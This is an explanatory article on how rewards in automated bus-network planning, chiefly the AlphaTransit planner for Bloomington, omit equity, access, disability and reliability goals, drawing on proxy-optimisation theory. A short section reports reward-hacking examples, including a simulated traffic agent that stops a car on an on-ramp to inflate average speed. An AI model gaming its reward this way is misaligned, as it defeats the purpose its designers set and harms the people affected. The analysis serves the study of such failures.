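# Omitted objectives in automated planning: how a service-rate reward can leave out equity, accessibility and reliability

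## What a planning optimiser does and what service rate counts

A city has a fixed number of buses and must decide which streets they will serve. Automated planning gives part of that work to a program. The transport agency supplies a description of the road network, the trips people are likely to make and the buses it owns, along with a formula for scoring any proposed set of routes. The program searches for the set that scores highest. Similar programs choose sites for charging stations and send ride-hailing cars to callers. In each case, an aim that the formula leaves out can affect the plan only by accident, even if the city cares about it a great deal.

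Human Transit's *Basics*, an explainer on the website of the transit consultant Jarrett Walker, describes an invented town with 18 buses, where most homes and jobs lie along a few main roads. To attract as many riders as possible, the town would run all 18 buses on those roads, which keeps waits short but leaves some places without service. To put a stop near everyone, it would run a route along every street, but each route would be so infrequent that few people would use it. Both networks cost the same to run. Real networks mix these two deliberate extremes. Someone has to say what the buses are for before a program can choose a network, and Walker thinks this question has no technical answer.

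### The parts of a planner

In this setting, a *planner* is the program, as distinct from the human planners who design networks by hand. Every planner needs a set of decisions, which are the quantities it may change. For a bus network, these are usually the routes, each an ordered list of stops, and often the frequency of buses on each route.

It also needs a *demand matrix*, a table with a row for every origin and a column for every destination. Each entry gives the number of trips assumed between the two, say in the morning peak hour. Duran-Micco and Vansteenwegen reviewed 95 studies in *A survey on the transit network design and frequency setting problem* and found that researchers typically take this table as given and hold it constant over the planning period. Because the entries usually come from records or surveys of past travel, they miss latent demand, the trips people would make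 if a service existed. For example, the table leaves out the commute of someone who turned down a night-shift job because no bus runs at that hour.

A simulator or cost model then predicts how passengers would use a proposed network. In the simplest models, everyone takes the quickest path, and each change of bus adds a fixed penalty, usually five minutes. More detailed simulators move buses and cars along the streets and let queues form. The *reward* reduces the prediction to one number, for instance by adding points for passengers carried and subtracting points for waiting time and buses used. A gain on one term can therefore offset a loss on another. Constraints, by contrast, are conditions that a plan must meet whatever its score, such as a maximum route length or fleet size.

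The last part is a search method. *AlphaTransit* (Poudel, Swaminathan and Li, 2026), which presents a bus planner, gives a count of about 10<sup>82</sup> candidate networks for Bloomington, Indiana, a small city with 16 bus routes. Methods that guarantee the best answer work only on very small or very simplified cases. Researchers have used one test network of just 15 stops since 1979, and they found optimal solutions for it only recently. Most planners therefore generate a network, alter it, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat.

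Reinforcement learning searches by trial and score. In its standard form, described in *A Bibliometric Analysis and Review on Reinforcement Learning for Transportation Applications* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a program observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. When the task is to draw bus routes, the state is the street map with the routes drawn so far, an action adds one more stop, and the main reward comes after the finished network has been run through the simulator. The program starts with more or less random choices. After each batch of networks it adjusts its policy, the rule that gives each possible next step a probability, so that steps that led to high scores become more likely. It looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of *G* = Σ γ<sup>t</sup>*r*<sub>t</sub>, where *r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number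 between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Only these rewards guide the search, so if two networks earn the same reward and one leaves a district without service, the program does not favour the other.

Optimisers for bus networks are still mostly confined to research. Duran-Micco and Vansteenwegen write that agencies hardly use them to design real networks, and that human planners still do most of the design by repeated revision. So a gap in a published reward has usually harmed nobody yet. It would do so only if an agency adopted the plan and its human planners missed or accepted the gap. Ride-hailing is closer to practical use, since software there assigns cars to passengers all day.

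### Service rate

*Service rate* is the share of counted travel demand that a plan serves. If the demand matrix holds 10,000 trips and the simulated buses carry 6,000 of them, the service rate is 60%.

Service rate is appealing partly because it is easy to measure. An agency can count boardings and an app can log requests, but fairness can't be counted this way. Service rate also measures something useful, since each served trip means someone got where they were going. Human Transit lists further benefits of high ridership, including less driving and a lower subsidy per rider. Service rate also lets planners compare very different methods on one scale. *Learning to Design City-scale Transit Routes* (Poudel and Li, 2025) reports that its program's network for Bloomington had a 25.6% higher service rate than the city's existing routes, in a simulation that assumed heavy use of buses. That is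 an informative test of how well the networks carry passengers, but a less fair test of the networks as a whole, because the agency also had to consider equity, coverage and a budget, as Poudel and colleagues acknowledge in the *AlphaTransit* paper.

Not every planner maximises service rate. Most of the studies in Duran-Micco and Vansteenwegen's survey minimise passengers' travel time, the operator's cost or a mixture of both, and many require the network to carry everyone in the demand matrix. Equity is also rare in the survey, which mentions one study with an equity constraint and another with equity indicators in its objective. Service rate becomes a prominent objective where some demand may go unmet. For example, *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (2021) uses the total number of requests served as one of its objectives.

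The same change to a network can raise or lower the service rate, depending on which trips the denominator includes. Suppose 1,000 people want to travel by bus in the peak hour, 600 of them between places that the network connects, and 480 of those get on a bus. The service rate is 80% if only connected trips count and 48% if all trips do. Now suppose the agency closes a poorly performing route that was the only connection for 100 of these people and carried 50 of them. The rate for connected trips rises to 86%, because the closure removes 100 people from the denominator but only 50 from the numerator. The rate for all trips falls to 43%, because the denominator is still 1,000.

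### Four goals that service rate can miss

Equity, access to opportunities, disability access and reliability can each get worse while service rate rises. The cases below are constructed, so they show that this can happen but not how often it happens in real cities.

**Equity** is the division of benefits and burdens between neighbourhoods or groups, and it can be defined in several ways. Zhou, Sherkat-Masoumi and Bodur (2026), in *Fairness-aware Strategic Design of Station-based Electric Car-Sharing Systems*, distinguish horizontal equity, which spreads infrastructure evenly over a city, from vertical equity, which directs more of it to disadvantaged people. Other definitions concern results. *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023) defines a service as fair to passengers if their chance of getting a ride does not depend on their origin or destination.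 The ride-pooling study compares the percentage of requests served in each neighbourhood. It uses neighbourhoods because its data did not include race or other protected characteristics, and it calls the choice of a definition morally laden. A claim that a plan is inequitable therefore means little without a definition of equity.

*Throughput-Fairness Tradeoffs in Mobility Platforms* (Balasingam, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two vehicles have six minutes to complete tasks for two customers, one whose tasks are tightly clustered and one whose tasks are spread out. (In the paper's ridesharing experiments, the "customers" are neighbourhoods of Manhattan.) A balanced schedule completes 40 tasks, 21 for the clustered customer and 19 for the dispersed one. The schedule with the highest total completes 41, split 28 to 13. A planner that counts only the total must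 choose the second schedule, which completes one more task overall but six fewer for the dispersed customer.

**Access to opportunities** is the number of jobs, schools, clinics or shops that a person can reach within a given time or cost. Walker, a guest on Strong Towns' *The Transit Tradeoff No City Can Escape*, asks how much of the city someone can reach in a reasonable time. Service rate counts only the trips that happen, so it can rise while access falls. Suppose an agency cuts its long cross-town routes into short shuttles around the centre and the university. Short trips free up seats quickly, so the same fleet carries more people and the service rate rises. But a cleaner on the edge of town now has to change buses twice to reach the industrial estate, and many jobs that were 45 minutes away now take an hour and a quarter to reach. Zhou and colleagues describe a related incentive in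 electric car-sharing. A long trip drains the battery and keeps the car off the road while it recharges, so an operator that maximises revenue has a reason to favour short trips.

**Disability access** is whether disabled people can use the service. Transport writers use "accessibility" both for this and for access to opportunities, and confusing the two can do harm, because a network may put a hospital within half an hour of every district and still be useless to a wheelchair user who cannot get to the stop. An agency might merge two parallel routes into one frequent route on the main road. More people ride because the wait is shorter, but the walk is longer. Someone who cannot manage an extra 400 metres, or cannot cross a road with no kerb ramps, can no longer use the service. The score may not reflect this loss, since the basic version of the network design problem attaches demand directly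 to stops and leaves out the walk. In Des Moines, Iowa, the streets make some bus stops difficult or dangerous to reach, according to Strong Towns. Human Transit counts access for people with severe needs among the purposes of a coverage network, which a pure ridership goal rules out.

**Reliability** is how closely and consistently the service matches what the agency promised, including on bad days. Kepaptsoglou and Karlaftis (2009), in *Transit Route Network Design Problem*, place it among the most important qualities of a public transport system, along with frequency, coverage and comfort. Timetables normally include spare minutes at the end of each route so that a late bus can start its next trip on time. If the agency removes those minutes, the same buses make more trips and carry more people on an ordinary day. But when an accident blocks a road, each late arrival causes a late departure,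 and the delay continues through the afternoon. A planner that scores plans on one typical morning will favour the timetable without the spare minutes. Better simulation can only partly correct this because, as Li and colleagues note, disruptions and accidents are hard to measure or simulate.

### Omission, poor measurement and loopholes

A high-scoring plan can turn out badly because the reward left out a goal, because it measured a goal badly, or because the planner found a loophole. People often confuse these problems, which need different repairs.

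*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives a well-known example of omission. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The paper argues that an objective about one part of the world may amount to indifference about the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the features that designers leave out as seemingly irrelevant but ultimately important. That description fits transport imperfectly, because bus planners do not think equity is irrelevant. Two other causes the paper mentions, value that is hard to measure and the cost of engineering, seem to fit better.

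A poorly measured goal does have a term in the reward, but the term is a bad one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan et al., 2022) sorts such errors into three types: wrong weights on the right quantities, a different quantity standing in for the same concept, and measurement over too narrow a domain. One of its traffic examples, a reward that monitors speed only near a motorway merge, is of the last type. Similarly, if a demand matrix is built only from commuting trips, "demand served" covers only part of the demand, and for a retired person the effect is much the same as having no term at all.

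A loophole is a way of scoring well that defeats the purpose of the score. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) studies a simulated on-ramp where the designers want short commutes and reward high average speed. The program, which controls some of the cars, permanently stops one on the ramp so that motorway traffic doesn't have to slow for merging cars. Average speed is high, but the drivers stuck behind the stopped car never arrive. This example involves both poor measurement and a loophole, because speed was the wrong quantity to reward and the search found the plan in which that error was largest.

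Omission, the main subject of what follows, involves no such trick. Putting all 18 buses on the main roads is the correct answer to the ridership formula, and an engineer who checked the program for bugs or exploits would find none.

### Goodhart's law

Discussions of all these faults tend to cite Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relation to national income. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart suggested that any regularity economists observe in their statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon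 it for control purposes". A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first reference to the law.

Goodhart did not intend the sentence as a theory. A first-person account on the blog Central Bank Online describes it as a humorous aside based on limited observation, and Radix UK's *Big data* quotes Goodhart telling an interviewer that it was "a throwaway line in a speech". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities. According to McIntyre (2000), Strathern was following an earlier discussion by Keith Hoskin.

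The law fits poor measurement and loopholes better than it fits omission. The money targets failed because the statistic no longer meant what it had before. A service rate can stay accurate, with every counted trip really served, while the plan that maximises it abandons a district. A high rate is then no longer a reliable sign of a good network overall. Treating it as one was reasonable while the people drawing the routes also considered coverage and fairness, but neither is part of the objective when a program maximises the rate alone.

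## The reward of one bus-network optimiser, term by term

AlphaTransit, the Bloomington bus planner that Poudel and colleagues published in May 2026, has a reward with seven terms, which cover waiting, riding, duplicated routes and the number of buses as well as the service rate. But Poudel and colleagues list as a limitation that the reward "does not explicitly encode equity, accessibility, reliability, budget, or robustness constraints". The formula shows which riders add least to the reward when the planner serves them.

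### How AlphaTransit draws a network

The planner works on a simplified map of the city with 143 nodes (points where a bus could stop) and 243 stretches of road between them. Every route starts at the transit centre, as the real ones do, and grows by one neighbouring node at a time until it has 14 stops or there is no new neighbouring node to add. A full network takes about 200 such choices, and the simulator scores it only at the end. Early choices are hard to judge as a result, because a stop that looks useful on the third route may also be served by the twelfth.

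AlphaTransit deals with this by combining a neural network with a tree search, much as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. Given a half-drawn map, the neural network assigns a probability to each possible next stop and estimates the score that the finished bus network will get. Before each choice, the search tries 500 continuations. At every step of a continuation it follows the stop with the highest value of

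*Q* + *cP*√(1 + Σ*N*) / (1 + *N*)

where *Q* is the average estimated score of earlier continuations through that stop, *P* is the neural network's probability for it, *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it, Σ*N* is the total for all the options, and *c* is a constant. The second part shrinks as *N* grows. So the search begins with the stops that the neural network favours, gives neglected ones a chance, and spends more and more of its effort on those with good estimates. AlphaTransit then usually adds the stop that the search tried most often.

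Once all 16 routes exist, a traffic simulator models about 2.7 hours of a morning peak and returns the reward. Training brings the neural network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the simulator's rewards. The search uses these estimates instead of running the simulator, so each choice takes about 7 seconds, compared with nearly 12 minutes for a version that runs the simulator for every continuation.

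After AlphaTransit has designed the routes, a fixed rule sets how often the buses run. It schedules just enough buses to carry the passengers on each route's busiest stretch, with a minimum of one an hour. If 40-seat buses may run full, a route with 200 passengers an hour on its busiest stretch gets five buses an hour, and a route with 30 gets one. A quiet suburb therefore gets an hourly bus, and AlphaTransit cannot give it more frequent service even where that would raise the score. Poudel and colleagues mention this possibility for connector routes, which have few passengers of their own but help people change between other routes.

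### The seven terms

The reward for a finished network is

*R* = 60Ψ + 45ρ − 20*w* − 10*v* − 10ω − 2(*B*/16) + 12*u*

| Term | Definition | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ψ (coverage) | Share of the trips in the demand matrix whose two ends the routes connect, with or without a change of bus | +0.60 per percentage point |
| ρ (service) | Share of the whole city's bus demand that boards a bus | +0.45 per percentage point |
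| *w* (wait) | Served riders' mean wait, divided by 30 minutes and capped at 1 | −0.67 per minute |
| *v* (ride) | Served riders' mean time on board, divided by 40 minutes | −0.25 per minute |
| ω (overlap) | How far routes share the same streets, from 0 (no sharing) to 1 (every route uses every street in the network) | −0.10 per percentage point |
| *B* (buses) | Number of buses the network needs | −0.125 per bus |
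| *u* (utilisation) | Average share of bus capacity in use | +0.12 per percentage point |

The right-hand column gives the rates at which the planner trades one aim against another. One more percentage point of coverage, for example, is worth almost five buses. Poudel and colleagues ran one set of experiments with 30% of all trips going by bus and another with every trip going by bus. They say the all-bus objective puts more weight on service, so the rates in the table don't hold for both. At these rates, AlphaTransit's 267 buses in the all-bus case would take 33 points off its reward, while its mean wait of 8.5 minutes would take off less than 6.

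Of the formula's seven terms, coverage comes closest to protecting remote districts. The planner receives credit for coverage as soon as a route connects two places, even if the bus comes once an hour and few people board. But coverage counts trips, so a district with few trips in the demand matrix adds little to the score, however much its residents need a bus. All seven terms treat riders the same regardless of neighbourhood or income, so the penalty for long waits is the same even if they are all in the poorest part of town.

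Coverage is also only loosely related to access to opportunities. It records only whether the routes connect a trip already in the table, so a 90-minute connection earns as many coverage points as a 10-minute one.

The formula accounts even less for disabled riders. Journey time includes waiting and riding but not walking. The 143 nodes cover 152 square kilometres, an average of about one square kilometre each, so the uncounted walk can be long. The simulator's settings contain a single access radius of half a kilometre, with no separate figure for people who walk slowly or use a wheelchair. Changing buses has no term of its own either and lowers the reward only through the minutes it adds, although nearly 83% of the completed trips on AlphaTransit's network (in the 30% case) involve at least one change. Having to change may stop a blind passenger, or someone with a pushchair, from travelling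 at all.

On reliability, the wait term captures some ordinary delay, because the simulator lets traffic jams build up and spread. But demand is fixed, and the simulated morning has no accidents or breakdowns. The overlap term might make bad days worse by discouraging two routes on one street. That overlap looks wasteful on a normal morning, but if one route stops running, its passengers can catch another bus.

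### Averages over served riders

The wait and ride terms are averages over the people who board. Suppose nine of ten people waiting at stops board after 5 minutes, and the tenth gives up. The mean wait of those who board is 5 minutes. If the planner extends a route so that the tenth person can board after 50 minutes, the mean rises to 9.5 minutes, although nobody is worse off and one more person is served.

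If a network already serves *n* riders with a mean wait of *W*, adding *m* riders who each wait *x* minutes changes the mean by *m*(*x* − *W*)/(*n* + *m*). The reward on this term therefore falls when new riders wait longer than the current mean and rises when they wait less. The same holds for time on board. Long waits and long rides are most common at the edge of a city, where routes are long and the load rule schedules few buses. Plans that serve riders near the centre therefore tend to score better on these averages, even though the formula doesn't include location.

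Poudel and colleagues count a rider as served if the person has finished the trip or is on a bus when the simulation ends. Both averages therefore leave out anyone still at a stop, probably including some of the people who waited longest. Poudel and Li, who built an earlier planner for the same city in December 2025, included people still at stops in the mean wait they reported, but not in the travel time they used for training. The difference seems small for the existing routes, whose mean wait in the 30% case is 14.2 minutes in the earlier paper and 14.0 in the later one.

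The wait term is also capped, so once the mean wait reaches 30 minutes, longer waits don't reduce the reward any further. None of the ten methods that Poudel and colleagues compared in Bloomington comes close to the cap, as the longest mean wait is just over 23 minutes. The cap would matter only for a much sparser network.

### A hundred riders at the edge of town

A calculation using the weights in the table above and invented figures for a city shows how much the averages matter. People want to make 10,000 trips by bus, and the network serves 3,000 of them, with a mean wait of 7 minutes and a mean ride of 28 minutes. The planner could extend a route to an outlying estate that now has no connection. All 100 people there who want to travel would board, with a wait of 25 minutes and a ride of 45 minutes. Overlap and utilisation would stay the same.

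The 100 trips are 1% of the total, so the extension gains 0.60 points for coverage and 0.45 for service, or 1.05 in all. But it also raises the mean wait from 7 to 7.58 minutes, which subtracts 0.387 points, and the mean ride from 28 to 28.55 minutes, which subtracts 0.137. Together these losses come to 0.52 points, about half of the gain. Each extra bus subtracts another 0.125 points, so the remaining 0.53 points are enough to offset four. If the estate needs five, the planner gets a higher reward by leaving it out.

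If the 100 new riders have average times, the reward gains the same 1.05 points and loses nothing, which is enough to justify eight extra buses. If they live near the centre, with a wait of 4 minutes and a ride of 12, they also improve both averages, and the total gain is enough to justify nine. The planner will therefore add a bus for about 12 new riders with average journeys, but it needs about 24 from the estate.

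Long waits are bad for passengers, and a city might reasonably put its next bus where it saves the most time. But this reward falls when people on the estate make slow journeys and leaves out the journeys they can't make, even though they would choose a slow bus over no bus. Suppose instead that the wait term covered everyone who wants to travel and counted each unserved person as a 30-minute wait. The extension would then lower the mean from 23.1 minutes to 23.05, because 100 people would go from 30 minutes to 25. Those riders would add 0.03 points on this term, where they now subtract 0.39.

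The extension still has a positive value in the original formula, so AlphaTransit is not biased against outlying riders in every case, but it requires more of them per bus. How often that changes a route in Bloomington depends on the actual numbers of riders and buses at each place, which Poudel and colleagues do not report.

### Two denominators for one word

To get the service term used in training, Poudel and colleagues divide the number of people who board by the whole city's bus demand. For the service rate in the published results, they divide by reachable demand instead, which is the part of that demand whose origins and destinations the network connects.

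The published service rate and the training reward can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose a city has 10,000 bus trips. A compact network connects 5,000 of them and 4,500 people board, so its published service rate is 90%. A wider network connects 8,000 trips and 6,400 people board, for a rate of 80%. The compact network has the higher rate but carries 1,900 fewer people. The training reward favours the wider network, giving it 76.8 points for coverage and service together, against 50.3 for the compact one, before any deductions for buses or time.

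AlphaTransit never trains on the published service rate, so the rate gives it no incentive to leave places unserved. The risk arises when people use the results, for example when an agency compares two candidate networks by their service rates alone.

This probably explains some odd figures in the published results. In the all-bus experiment, a program generated routes by choosing each next stop at random. These routes had an average service rate of 62.8%, higher than the 58.4% for Bloomington's existing routes, but passengers completed only 37 trips per kilometre of random route, compared with 62 on the existing ones. The random routes would have to be about two thirds longer to carry as many people, which is unlikely because none has more than 14 stops. More likely, they connected a smaller part of the city's demand and served a larger share of that part.

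Poudel and colleagues also tested AlphaTransit on a map of Laval, Quebec, without retraining it. In the 30% case, a simple method that favours short streets reached a service rate of 90.7% with 72 buses, while AlphaTransit reached 89.3% with 241. AlphaTransit's routes carried about 50% more people per kilometre. The service rates do not measure how many people each network carried in total, which an agency would want to know.

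The earlier planner did train on the reachable-demand rate. Poudel and Li scored finished networks as 30Ψ + 15σ − 15τ − 10ω, where Ψ is the share of the city's demand that the routes connect, σ is the reachable-demand rate, and τ is the mean travel time in hours of people who boarded, capped at 1. The reward had no separate term for waiting and no penalty for extra buses. Closing a poorly used connection could raise σ by shrinking its denominator, but it also lowered Ψ. For a small connection that nobody boards, the gain on σ outweighs the loss on Ψ only if σ is more than twice Ψ. This can't happen once the routes connect half of the city's demand, so the coverage term probably prevented this fault in practice. AlphaTransit removed the fault altogether by changing the denominator, but it kept the travel-time average over served riders.

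### Whose trips the planner counts

The discussion so far treats the demand matrix as an accurate record of who wants to travel. The matrix comes from a US Census Bureau dataset of where people live and work. Poudel and colleagues took the 2022 figures for 1,475 census blocks in and around Bloomington and assigned each block to its nearest node. Because the data cover only commutes, the team scaled the flows by 150% to allow for school, shopping and other trips. They then assumed that 11% of a day's travel falls in the peak hour.

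Scaling changes the total number of trips but not their pattern. A street of retired people with no commuters still has no trips. A supermarket attracts trips from where its staff live, regardless of where its customers live. The table also omits latent demand, as most such tables do.

The matrix omits students' trips to class, which is a large gap in a university town. Bloomington Transit, which runs the buses, lists 15 routes on its website, and four have "campus" in their names. The matrix treats the university as a workplace, so trips to it start where its employees live, and a student without a job adds none. An optimiser might therefore lose almost nothing in the score by cutting a route between student flats and lecture halls, even if the real buses on it were full.

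The planner works from a table with three columns, for origin, destination and volume. The public copy, which the Hugging Face account matrix-multiply posted as *bloomington-tndp*, has 5,737 rows, and its largest entry is 68 trips an hour from node 1 to node 129. It has no column for age, income, disability or car ownership, so nobody could add an equity term to the reward without first adding data.

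The split between buses and cars is also an assumption. Poudel and colleagues fix it before the simulation starts, so the quality of service cannot change how many people take the bus. They call a 30% bus share typical of urban areas, citing a study of public transport in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. That seems high for Bloomington, a small city in Indiana. A local news report, B Square Bulletin's *As fixed-route use slips, Bloomington Transit works on unified marketing, microtransit expansion*, describes falling ridership on the city's fixed routes. The results below therefore probably assume many more bus passengers than Bloomington has.

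### Results against the existing routes

Poudel and colleagues compared AlphaTransit with the existing routes and eight other methods. The table shows six of the ten networks, with 30% of demand going by bus.

| Network | Service rate | Mean wait (min) | Mean journey (min) | Trips with a change | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing routes | 42.8% | 14.0 | 46.8 | 86.1% | 89 |
| Genetic algorithm | 50.4% | 9.1 | 39.1 | 82.6% | 79 |
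| Neural evolutionary algorithm | 47.9% | 5.7 | 29.9 | 92.2% | 101 |
| Learning without search | 49.7% | 8.5 | 41.1 | 84.5% | 112 |
| Search without learning | 53.3% | 7.4 | 37.6 | 85.0% | 86 |
| AlphaTransit | 54.6% | 7.1 | 35.8 | 82.7% | 80 |

AlphaTransit's network has a service rate almost 12 percentage points higher than the existing routes, and it halves the mean wait with nine fewer buses. The gap in service rate is wider in the all-bus case, at 82.1% against 58.4%. Similar gains in the real city would benefit many passengers, including poor ones. A gain of this size matters despite the omissions in the reward.

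The comparison has some limits. In the simulation, the existing routes follow the agency's streets but not its timetable, because the load rule sets the bus frequency in every network. Poudel and colleagues also simplified the real routes so that buses follow the same path in both directions. Finally, they trained AlphaTransit on the same simulated demand they tested it on, an advantage the agency's planners did not have.

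The genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of networks, recombines the best and alters them at random, is the fairest automated method to compare with AlphaTransit because it optimised the same reward. In the all-bus case, it came within a percentage point of AlphaTransit's service rate (81.2%) after 8 hours of computing, compared with at least 24 for AlphaTransit. The neural evolutionary algorithm optimised a different cost formula, so its lower service rate is less informative. Its average waits and journeys are short, but they exclude more than half of the reachable demand, and 92% of its completed trips involve a change of bus.

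Comparing AlphaTransit with learning without search shows most clearly that a network with a high service rate can leave places without a stop. AlphaTransit covers 117 of the 143 nodes and learning without search covers 138, while the existing routes cover 114. Poudel and colleagues describe AlphaTransit's network as more targeted, which is fair, because it serves a larger share of reachable demand with 32 fewer buses. A city that wanted a bus near everyone might still prefer the broader network and accept the extra cost.

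### The places behind the node counts

A count of nodes does not show who gains or loses service. Poudel and Li compared their earlier planner's network with the existing routes node by node. The new network served 117 nodes and the existing routes 114, but the new network added 27 nodes and dropped 24. The dropped nodes could be low-income estates or business parks with few residents. AlphaTransit's total in the 30% case is also 117, so it may involve a similar exchange. Poudel and colleagues map the routes but do not break down service by neighbourhood, income or disability.

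The evidence from AlphaTransit therefore shows that the reward lacks terms for goals the city cares about, but not that this omission causes harm. Nobody has measured how the resulting network would affect those goals, and there is no sign that Bloomington has adopted the routes. As of early December 2026, neither paper appears to have a later version that fills the gap.

The city cares about these goals. The agency's board approved a strategic plan in January 2023, and Bloomington Transit's *Transform BT* gives its aim as better mobility for everyone in the community. B Square Bulletin's *Strategic plan for Bloomington Transit calls for collaboration* reports that the plan names equity alongside mobility and economic development. The agency also runs BT Access, a service for disabled riders, and BLink, an on-demand service that it may extend to the whole city, but the simulator includes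 neither. Someone who loses a bus stop in the model might still have a ride in Bloomington, and the reward omits what that ride would cost the agency.

Poudel and colleagues warn that optimised plans could cause harm if they replace community input, or if objectives based on total demand underserve riders whose needs the data miss. They suggest adding constraints that make the trade-offs between neighbourhoods visible, and other researchers have tried fairness rewards in simulation. A first check would be much simpler. The public dataset includes the coordinates of every node and the existing routes, and the regional planning organisation's transport plan for 2050, BMCMPO (2025), contains a map of low-income population density. Anyone could run the published code and lay AlphaTransit's routes over that map to see whether the 26 uncovered nodes are in low-income areas. The results might even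 be good for low-income residents, if they live mostly along the busy roads where waits have fallen.

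## What theory says about leaving a goal out

When a reward omits a goal, the plan may not serve that goal at all, or the included terms may support it by accident. Economists and AI safety researchers have proved results about both outcomes. How well the plan serves the omitted goal depends largely on whether the goals compete for the same resources, how quickly returns diminish, and how far performance on the omitted goal can fall.

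### A model with missing attributes

The most direct model of omission comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. A person cares about *L* attributes of the world. For a transport agency, these might be trips served, evening buses on the outskirts, working lifts at stations and spare minutes in the timetable. The person's true utility *U* rises whenever any attribute rises. The model represents limited resources as a constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 on the state *s*. *C* also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of the resources. Each attribute has a minimum value.

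The person cannot write down all of *U*, so they give the optimiser a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes (*J* < *L*). The optimiser changes the state step by step, within the budget, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model makes no other assumption about how the optimiser works.

By Theorem 1, if the state settles at some final point, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. To see why, suppose the optimiser has finished and the lifts, which the proxy leaves out, still get slightly more maintenance than the minimum. Cutting that maintenance a little would free money, because every attribute costs something, and the money could pay for a few more served trips, which the proxy counts. The new state would be affordable and have a higher score, so the optimiser had not finished.

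This alone does not make the final state bad. The minimum might be acceptable, or the gain in served trips might be worth the loss.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the final state must be bad. It concerns the set of feasible states whose true utility is at least some level *u*. The set is compact if it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. If it is compact for every *u*, then optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push true utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is, provided that the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. If the set is not compact for some *u*, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

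The proof extends the previous one. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the optimiser can reduce the omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy counts. The new state scores higher than anything in the set, so it lies outside the set. Since it is still feasible, its utility must be below *u*. This works only if the omitted attribute is still above its minimum before the reduction, which is why the minimum matters.

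Compactness means roughly that extreme trade-offs are bad ones. It fails if an hour of bus service is worth the same in two districts, costs the same in both, and keeps its value however many hours a district already has. The optimiser could then move hours from one district to the other forever without changing the total value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds, under some further conditions, when each attribute's *sensitivity* falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Sensitivity is the extra utility per extra unit of budget spent on an attribute, or (∂*U*/∂*s*<sub>i</sub>)/(∂*C*/∂*s*<sub>i</sub>). Most public services probably have diminishing returns of this kind; for example, a fifth bus an hour helps passengers less than the first.

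### Four attributes and a budget of 100

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy.

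The table follows the optimiser from an invented starting point at which diversity and well-being are high and some of the budget is unspent.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Unspent budget used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

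Optimising the incomplete proxy improves outcomes for most of the process. It first puts idle resources to use, then corrects an imbalance, since revenue and engagement began too low. The harm comes later, as the optimiser sacrifices more and more diversity and well-being for smaller and smaller gains in revenue and engagement. Someone who checked the results halfway through would have good reason to trust the proxy.

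The loss in this example has a limit, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as a case of Theorem 2. The square of diversity counts against the budget, so lowering diversity below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it. The optimiser therefore stops lowering diversity at zero, and true utility ends at 14.14.

Replacing the squares with exponentials removes the limit on how bad the outcome can get. Let the sum of *e*<sup>s</sup> over the four attributes be at most 4. The best state then has all four at 0, for a total of 0. If the omitted attributes can fall to −1, the state that maximises the proxy has a total of about −1. If they can fall to −10, the total is nearly −19. The counted attributes are barely higher than in the first case, so the total depends almost entirely on how low the omitted attributes can fall.

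### Holding the rest fixed, or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. For both, they assume that the conditions of Theorem 2 hold, that *U* is concave (roughly, returns diminish) and that *C* is convex (roughly, marginal costs rise).

One remedy is to forbid the optimiser from changing any attribute that the proxy omits. With diversity and well-being held at 6, the optimiser in the example can only spend the idle budget, and it stops at 19.48. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, as long as the proxy values the counted attributes correctly. But nobody has written down the long list of omitted attributes, and the paper concedes that holding them all fixed is hard. A transport agency could approximate this remedy with a rule that no neighbourhood loses service. The rule would protect people who have good service now, but it would not help districts that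 have always had poor service.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state and either gives the optimiser a new proxy or switches it off. This doesn't help with a sufficiently bad optimiser, which might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. The safest policy would be to switch it off at once. The remedy therefore depends on the assumption that the optimiser is *efficient*, meaning that it cuts an omitted attribute only to free resources for one the proxy counts.

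Under Theorem 3, the proxy should include the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. Close to the current state, any efficient gain in such a proxy also raises true utility. In the example, sensitivity is 1/(2*s), so revenue and engagement start at 0.25 and the other two at about 0.08. The designers are right to count revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and should then stop. In general, the guarantee ends when the most sensitive omitted attribute is as sensitive as the counted ones, which may happen before the best state is reached. Combining the remedies does reach the best state. At each step, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and everything else stays fixed.

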